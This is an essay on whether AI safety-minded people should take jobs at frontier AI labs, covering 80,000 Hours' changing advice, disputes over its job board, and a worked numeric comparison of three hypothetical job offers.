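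The difficulty of modeling replaceability is a less convincing reason for setting it aside. Ignoring replaceability in effect sets *r* to zero, which assumes that one more person means one more worker. Christiano's answer to Kuhn applies here too, because if nobody knows what would have happened, that assumption is also a guess.

The replies fit 80,000 Hours' view that safety roles in labs can be very hard to fill. The review treats both safety staff and capabilities engineers as scarce, so scarcity does little to favour either job. The case for the safety job must therefore rest on what the two jobs do and on whether safety roles are in fact harder to fill.

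80,000 Hours says the roles it has in mind are hard to fill because they require a lot of skill, sometimes many years of experience and a thorough understanding of both the risks and the technology. That describes senior staff better than a junior researcher who competes with dozens of qualified people. The 2023 version of its advice listed "extremely competitive to enter" among the drawbacks of lab work, but the revision dropped it.

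### The job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and the jobs it lists have caused more argument than its articles. In 2022 a forum post, *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, pointed readers to engineering jobs on the board. Niel Bowerman, who was then responsible for the board, commented that it listed several technical roles, including some in AI capabilities, mainly for career capital. He wanted people to take these roles so that they could later help make powerful AI go well. One reader replied that few jobs do as much harm as those in AI capabilities, and that a junior engineer was unlikely to change the company.

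In an informal Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% said they hadn't known that the job board listed some jobs for direct impact and others for career capital, and said this mattered. The critic who ran the poll granted that taking a harmful job to do more good later might sometimes be right, but he objected to sending other people into such a job without telling them. Many of the board's users had found the site through a search engine, and he doubted that they were the right people to reform a lab from within.

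Staff answered that they couldn't label each vacancy, because almost every job offers some direct impact and some training. Someone in a policy job, for example, might achieve little in the first year and a lot in the fifth. Some young users wanted the career-capital jobs to stay because they needed experience. Staff rewrote the board's explanations, and by September 2023 the critic considered the complaint mostly resolved. Conor Barnes, who took over the board, has since pointed out that listings in one category carry a "Career development" tag.

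Labels did not satisfy people who thought lab jobs should not be listed at all. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, the forum writer Remmelt complained that some listed lab jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support and had nothing to do with safety. Remmelt had raised this privately with staff nine months earlier and thought applicants should hear about the companies' past behaviour. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, replied by February 2024 that working in a lab can be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles". He called this the core reason for listing such jobs.

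The resignations at OpenAI that spring changed the job board's approach. In July, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) that the company had broken too many promises to deserve free recruits. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good there if they understood the company's politics and could keep their own judgment. A job board can't select for those qualities, because anybody can click on a listing.

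The board's manager replied that a listing was not an endorsement. Staff had already cut the OpenAI listings down to information security and direct safety work, a small share of what the company advertised. They kept the security jobs because they thought it was better for the world if even a reckless company's models didn't leak. Raemon was willing to set the security jobs aside but still questioned the safety jobs, and put a 60% chance on one of them being capabilities work labeled as safety. Raemon also asked how the staff would know if OpenAI called a useless job "alignment".

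The manager said staff would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year or gave safety less weight in its stated goals. This test would identify a team that does nothing for safety, but not one whose safety research also improves products. For example, OpenAI's work on RLHF would have passed easily because it was published.

Another commenter applied the counterfactual question to the job board itself, asking what a listing for OpenAI adds when anyone able to do useful safety work there has surely heard of it. The commenter thought the listing might persuade someone who is hesitating, but mainly by making the job look approved. Staff rewrote the disclaimers in response. The criticism is fair for the largest labs, but it applies much less to a small nonprofit that few applicants would otherwise find.

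The manager later said that the board's policy is not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies. It also would not post a job that does harm on balance in the hope that a reader would do less harm than the next candidate, because the manager considered that too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. It would not post a job that only does good if the person does it badly, either. 80,000 Hours thus gave up in practice the defence of harmful jobs for which it had apologised in 2015. The board might still list a role in which the average recruit would make things worse if it expected its own users to make them better, but the manager could not think of a case.

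The newest dispute is about whether there are enough jobs. A forum post of February 2026, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why strong candidates still struggle to find work in fields that are supposedly short of people. The author argued that if employers can't grow because coordinating more people is too difficult, then helping them coordinate would itself be valuable work. Conor Barnes replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills and background a role requires, and that a field can need more people while its organisations lack the managers to absorb them.

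One more good applicant is valuable when suitable applicants are scarce, but not when managers are. Barnes's reply therefore supports the advice to go into AI safety more strongly for people who can manage others or already know the field than for people who would need a manager's time.

Even so, the board now directs more people towards AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had progressed faster than the author expected. The board still lists junior jobs in those fields. The change could ease the shortage of supervisors if it moves experienced managers into AI safety, but if it mostly moves people who want research posts, more of them will compete for the same places.

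### Advice from outside and after

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks 80,000 Hours is far too tolerant of lab jobs. In a 2024 interview republished in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), he accepts safety jobs at a lab if the applicant has checked that the work is real and won't end up as capabilities work. He thinks a person could also reasonably consider Anthropic, provided they make up their own mind and would leave at once if asked to do something harmful. But he calls it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his fears to build frontier models for career capital or influence, since people can learn to work with AI in plenty of places that don't advance the frontier.

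He thought that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were directly advancing the most dangerous capabilities, which counts against the argument from 6,000 conference authors. If the number is 1,000 instead of 5,000, the average engineer in the earlier example brings powerful AI forward by 6.6 hours instead of 1.3. The labs have grown a lot since he spoke, which reduces each engineer's effect, although many of the new staff don't train models.

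Mowshowitz also rejects taking a lab job in the hope of doing less harm than the person who would otherwise fill it, and thinks that even trustworthy people shouldn't trust themselves to carry out such a plan. Wiblin replied that advisers who normally agree are "all across the map" on this question, and that some think it would be insane not to take almost any job at a leading lab. Mowshowitz considers himself a moderate because he knows reasonable people who would have nothing to do with the labs.

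Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice in 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. He moved mainly because he thought his background in philosophy suited him especially well to that particular job. He also expected to learn a great deal from seeing how a lab makes decisions he had long written about as an outsider. He was not sure it was the right move. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions helps less.

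Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do useful things that only frontier companies can do. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But his decision depends on whether his own work there would do good at the margin, rather than on his overall view of the company. He knows people who work on safety at companies he considers more harmful, and thinks they are right to be there.

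Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the safety field's talent. If most safety researchers work at one company, they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise their employer, and all suffer if the company goes wrong. They might also do more good spread across governments, nonprofits and other labs. He says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on this, because he can do his particular job better at Anthropic.

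That answer is reasonable for a job with few other suitable candidates. It works less well for an ordinary safety engineer, who also has to consider the job they would leave. Suppose Anthropic could have hired someone nine tenths as good from outside the field, while the nonprofit that loses the engineer can't find a replacement. Anthropic then gains a tenth of an engineer's work, and the nonprofit loses all of it. The move helps safety work overall only if the engineer achieves far more at the lab than at the nonprofit.

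Carlsmith also took precautions that other people could copy. Before he accepted, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely as long as he spoke for himself. He planned to keep his spending low enough that neither leaving nor a fall in the value of his shares would cause him hardship. He published his disagreements with the company, including his greater worry about AI systems that escape human control, so that people would not take his move for a full endorsement.

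Benjamin Todd's advice has moved away from the choice between engineering and research. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded in May, he reports that when 80,000 Hours asked organisations what they lacked most, many named operations, such as management, hiring and accounting. He also sees large shortages in communications and policy. He thinks more technical researchers would still be great, but that people without a technical background can move into useful work within months. As an example of the staff shortage, METR has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to start one or two a quarter.

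Todd also thinks time may be short. Forecasters he trusts gave a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026, and he cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of 60% by the end of 2028. He doesn't conclude that everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, because a new graduate has little influence now and may have more in ten years, while a senior official can act at once.

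Short timelines weaken the case for learning at a lab first. With the figures from the earlier example, going straight into safety does 3*T* units of good over *T* years, while starting with three years at a lab does 5*T* − 18, so the two are equal at nine years. If people's work on safety will matter for less than nine more years, the engineer would do more good by skipping the lab, even if they are certain to leave on time. Six months of training would make up for the delay much sooner, which fits Todd's advice to look for ways into the field that take months.

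The advisers differ less about whether lab work speeds up AI than about what can make up for it:

| Adviser | Replaceability | Speeding up AI, including spillover | Scarcity of people | Career capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, before 2015 | High, sometimes decisive | Not yet an issue in its career advice on replaceability | Low | Some |
| 80,000 Hours, 2015 | Uncertain, so rarely decisive | Treats harm in general as a reason for caution | High for skilled jobs | High |
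| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Low | A serious risk with unclear limits | High for engineers | High |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | Low | Probably harmful, but many junior roles are fine | Some | Very high early on |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Low; rejects it as an excuse | A strong reason to avoid most lab jobs | High in labs and in safety | High, with more warnings |
| The eleven experts of 80,000 Hours | Low | Divided | Some stress rare talent | Divided |
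| Mowshowitz | Rejects it as an excuse | Decisive | High; few people advance the frontier | Available elsewhere |
| Carlsmith | Some; his fit for one job matters | A real cost that a good role can outweigh | Worries that one lab takes too many people | Some; expects to learn a lot |
| Todd, in Qureshi | Low | Sees rapid automation of research as a danger | High in operations, communications and policy | Favours skills that people can use soon |

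## A worked comparison of three job offers

The advisers mostly agree on which considerations matter, but not on how large each one is. Numbers make it easier to see which disagreements would change a decision. Suppose an experienced engineer has offers for capabilities engineering at a frontier lab, engineering on the same lab's safety team, and a research post at a nonprofit safety group. The numbers below are illustrative, and some come from earlier estimates while others are guesses, so the totals matter less than how they change with each input.

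### One equation

For each offer,

value = *n* × *q* × (*S* − *C*) + *K*.

- ***n*** is the net addition, the number of extra workers the field gains when the engineer joins. It has no unit.
- ***q*** is the engineer's productivity relative to the average person in that kind of post. It has no unit either.
- ***S*** is safety progress, the number of hours by which one average extra worker in the post moves safety research forward over three years.
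- ***C*** is the cost of capabilities spillover, in hours of safety progress lost because the same worker brings powerful AI closer. For the capabilities job, this is the effect of the work itself.
- ***K*** is the later value of career capital, in hours of safety progress that the engineer adds in the following three years because of what the job taught them.

The baseline is an engineer who turns down all three offers and writes software that has no effect on AI risk.

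The earlier estimates of 1.3 hours for a lab engineer and 2.2 hours for a safety researcher already included a factor of one half for net addition. Removing it doubles them to 2.6 and 4.4. The 4.4 assumes a safety field of 3,000 people and applies here to both safety posts. If AI arriving one hour sooner means one hour less of safety progress, *C* is 2.6 for the capabilities job. *C* is set at 0.5 for the nonprofit post, about a fifth of that, and at 1.0 for the lab safety post, because the lab can put the post's results straight into products.

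The net addition is 0.5 for both lab jobs, which draw on the same pool of engineers. It is higher for the nonprofit, at 0.6, because many people with lab offers won't accept nonprofit pay. This is towards the lower end of the range for charity work. The engineer is average in all three posts, so *q* is 1.

For *K*, suppose that three years at a lab would let the engineer add one more hour of safety progress over the following three years, and that three years at the nonprofit would add half an hour. The engineer makes this gain only if they are then doing safety work. If the chance of that is 50% after the capabilities job and 80% after either safety post, *K* is 0.5 for the capabilities job, 0.8 for the lab safety post and 0.4 for the nonprofit. The gain from lab experience could be smaller. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of a former lab employee,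 especially one who still owns shares, and that pay at these companies often rewards people for staying through the first few years.

| | Capabilities engineering | Lab safety engineering | Nonprofit research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net addition, *n* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Relative productivity, *q* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety progress, *S* (hours) | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Cost of spillover, *C* (hours) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
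| Career capital, *K* (hours) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Total (hours)** | **−0.8** | **2.5** | **2.7** |

The totals come from these sums:

capabilities engineering = 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 2.6) + 0.5 = −1.3 + 0.5 = −0.8

lab safety engineering = 0.5 × 1 × (4.4 − 1.0) + 0.8 = 1.7 + 0.8 = 2.5

nonprofit research = 0.6 × 1 × (4.4 − 0.5) + 0.4 = 2.34 + 0.4 = 2.74

Over three years, the nonprofit post comes out 0.24 hours (about 14 minutes) ahead of the lab safety post. The capabilities job is more than three hours behind both.

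### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Capabilities | Lab safety | Nonprofit | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Nonprofit |
| The engineer is a weak researcher | −0.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | Lab safety |
| The nonprofit has fifty near-equal applicants | −0.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Lab safety |
| The lab's safety post would stay empty for a year | −0.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | Lab safety |
| The lab safety project also improves the product | −0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | Nonprofit |
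| Speeding up AI is harmless | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Nearly a tie |

**Weak researcher.** Good engineers don't always choose good research questions. If this one does half as much useful research as the average person in such a post, *q* falls to 0.5 and the nonprofit total to 1.6. The break-even value is about 0.9, so an engineer even a tenth less productive than the average researcher should prefer the lab's safety team. The 1.6 is probably too high, because a weak newcomer may displace someone better. If the newcomer displaces an average researcher 40% of the time, the field gains 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 of an average worker, and the total falls to 0.8.

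With fifty near-equal applicants, the nonprofit will certainly fill the post, so the net addition depends on what the runner-up does next. If there is a 20% chance that they find safety work that would otherwise go undone, *n* is 0.2 and the total is 1.2. The post needs a net addition of at least 0.54 to match the lab's safety team.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues, optimistically, that machine-learning experts willing to work for a government or a small charity are so scarce that, even when a post has several applicants, taking it frees one of them for a job that would have stayed empty. If that were always true, *n* would be close to one and the nonprofit total would be 4.3. The evidence on safety hiring suggests it is true of senior people but much less so of juniors. The freed applicant may also end up working on something else. *Replaceability with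 differing priorities* points out that, for someone whose priorities differ from the other applicants', a competitive post open to people with many different goals may be worth less than it seems.

If the lab couldn't fill its safety post for a year, the engineer would add a full worker in the first year and half a worker in each of the next two. The average net addition rises to 0.67 workers and the total to 3.1. The lab safety post has a higher total than the nonprofit post if it would otherwise stay empty for more than about five months. Daniel Ziegler's guess for his post at OpenAI was slightly longer than that.

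Public job listings are poor evidence of how long a post would stay empty. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a job-tracking site, lists an alignment researcher post that had been open for two years as of August and another safety research post that had been open for more than three. But most of the other old listings are for ordinary software and data engineers. A company may use one listing to hire dozens of people, so an old listing doesn't show that a post has stayed empty.

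Suppose the lab safety project also improves the product, and speeds up AI as much as average capabilities engineering does. The safety job's total falls to 1.7, which is still well above the capabilities job's total because the engineer also produces safety research. The two lab jobs are equal only if *C* for the safety job reaches 7.6 hours, about three times that of a capabilities engineer. A 9% chance of a result that brings AI forward by three days would be enough to make them equal. Three days is roughly the effect Christiano attributes to his early work on RLHF and language models.

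The more serious objection is that the safety work might achieve little. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* claims that the vast majority of safety work at labs enables or excuses further scaling without addressing the hard problems. Someone who believes this should raise *C* and also set *S* close to zero. With *S* at zero and *C* at 2.6, the lab safety post is worth −0.5, almost as bad as the capabilities job.

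**Harmless acceleration.** If AI arriving sooner does no harm, *C* is zero for all three jobs. The two safety posts are then within about two minutes of each other. The capabilities job becomes slightly useful but stays last, because it does nothing for safety during the three years. An engineer who rejects the whole case against speeding up AI would still have a reason to choose a safety post.

### Career capital and the salary

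The capabilities job needs a much larger *K* to compete. *K* would have to exceed 1.3 hours for the job to be better than taking none of the offers, and reach 4.0 hours to match the nonprofit post. If the engineer has a 50% chance of moving into safety, reaching 4.0 hours would require their later work to improve by 8 hours over three years instead of one. An average safety worker contributes 2.2 hours in that time.

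Counting only three later years favours the nonprofit. If the gains from experience last for ten years at the same rate, the totals are 0.4 for the capabilities job, 4.4 for the lab safety job and 3.7 for the nonprofit. The lab safety job has the highest total if the gains last more than 4.8 years.

It is hard to know how many years to count. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing each possible date for powerful AI by its probability and by how much a given plan would achieve in that case. For example, if there is a 60% chance that only two later years matter and a 40% chance that ten do, the average is 5.2 years, which slightly favours the lab safety post, whereas counting only the most likely case would favour the nonprofit.

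Skills may also lose value before the engineer can use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which is about fifteen months into the three years for someone who starts work at the end of 2026. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge results, so experience in setting priorities and judging results should keep its value longer than experience in running experiments.

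The equation leaves out donations, which can matter more than anything it includes. In rough notes on career choice, Christiano (2013) suggests comparing what a person's talent would add to a project with what their money would add, after adjusting both for what would have happened anyway. Suppose the engineer earns £250,000 at the lab and donates 30% of it to the nonprofit, where a researcher costs £150,000 a year including computing and overheads. The donation pays for half a post. Some people who fill new posts come from other safety jobs, and in the supply-and-demand model the share who come from outside the field is 1 − *n*, here 0.4. The donation is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 3.9, or about 0.8 hours.

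That brings the capabilities job up to roughly zero. If the safety team pays as well as the rest of the lab, the same donation raises the lab safety post to 3.3, well above the nonprofit. Donating about 9% of the salary would be enough to match the nonprofit. This assumes that a shortage of money limits the number of researchers. If a shortage of supervisors limits it instead, the donation may pay for nobody new. But if the field has many good applicants and too few funded posts, *n* is low, so joining adds less and donating adds more.

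### What the equation handles badly

The single totals don't show how uncertain each input is. The net addition alone could easily be 0.3 too high or too low for any of these posts. If every value in that range is equally likely, and the errors for the two safety posts are independent, the nonprofit post beats the other safety post only about 60 times in 100, while the capabilities job still loses every time.

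Some errors hardly matter because they affect both safety posts alike. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 people. Using that figure instead of 3,000 would make each safety worker's share five times as large, which would raise *S* to 21.9 and multiply *K* by five. The totals would then be 1.2, 14.5 and 14.8, in the same order as before. But the capabilities job would become better than taking none of the offers, because a later move into safety would be worth more.

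An average can also be a poor guide to a particular job. *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* is a back-of-the-envelope calculation about an engineer's side project. A commenter objected that the main risk comes from work that advances the frontier, and that average capabilities work might even slow AI down by distracting people. The post's author agreed that, in that case, the average is of little use for judging that project. The 2.6 hours used here has the same problem, because some lab jobs speed up AI far more than others.

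The equation has no term for influence inside the company, and even a little could change the result. The 14-minute gap between the two safety posts would disappear if the one at the lab gave the engineer a 1 in 700 chance of winning an extra week of safety testing that the next candidate would not have won. The capabilities job would need a chance of about 1 in 47 to match the nonprofit. Few people could tell before joining whether their chance was 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

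Employees sometimes have formal influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its sale of shares to the public, provides for a special class of employee shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. One employee among more than 5,000 would rarely decide such a vote, and employees who also own ordinary shares have a financial reason to vote for faster growth.

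However, Carlsmith argues that, to a first approximation, a new employee helps the institution move in whatever direction it is already going, although the person's own work can outweigh this. A respected safety engineer may help a lab recruit capabilities staff or reassure regulators, and *C* includes neither effect.

The equation leaves out moral limits. If *K* for the capabilities job were 4.1 hours, that job would rank first. But someone who believes it is wrong to help build systems that might kill people who never agreed to the risk should rule the offer out before calculating, because a few extra hours of safety progress would not change their mind. Carlsmith, who puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, treats whether a job does good overall and whether it is permissible as separate questions. 80,000 Hours is wary of taking a harmful job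 as part of a plan to do more good, because the same reasoning can excuse unethical acts, but it considers ruling out every such plan too dogmatic.

### What the engineer could find out

The engineer can replace some of these guesses with facts, the most useful being what each employer would do if the engineer declined. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* suggests asking the hiring manager directly what difference the applicant would make, and expects organisations in the effective altruism movement to think better of someone who asks. A manager who wants to hire the engineer may exaggerate, so it is better to ask about past events, such as how long the last vacancy on the team stayed open and what happened when somebody last turned down an offer. If the lab's safety team took more than five months to find someone else, the lab safety post moves ahead in this example.

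The nonprofit may not name the next candidate but can probably describe them. The engineer could ask whether that person already works in safety or has another safety offer, and whether the nonprofit can afford and wants to hire them both. If it would hire both, *n* would be close to one. A short paid research project would help both sides estimate *q*.

The engineer should ask the lab how often people move between teams and who decides. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that managers can tell staff to do work they never signed up for, and that those who refuse may lose their jobs. If the lab moved the engineer to capabilities work after the first of the three years, the value of the safety offer would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. Former members of the team can say whether the lab has moved people this way before, and may speak more freely than current ones.

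The capabilities offer could improve if the role shifted toward safety. One of the experts who advised 80,000 Hours recommends asking to work with the safety team instead of assuming that the only options are a pure capabilities role or no job at the lab. If the lab agreed to let the engineer spend half their time on safety, and followed through, the offer's value would rise from −0.8 to about 0.7.

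The engineer could also ask whether the lab published the safety team's last few projects, built them into a product or delayed a release because of them. 80,000 Hours recommends looking for costly signs of a company's priorities, such as large expenditures, rather than relying on its statements. One such sign is how much computing power the safety team received last year compared with what the company had promised.
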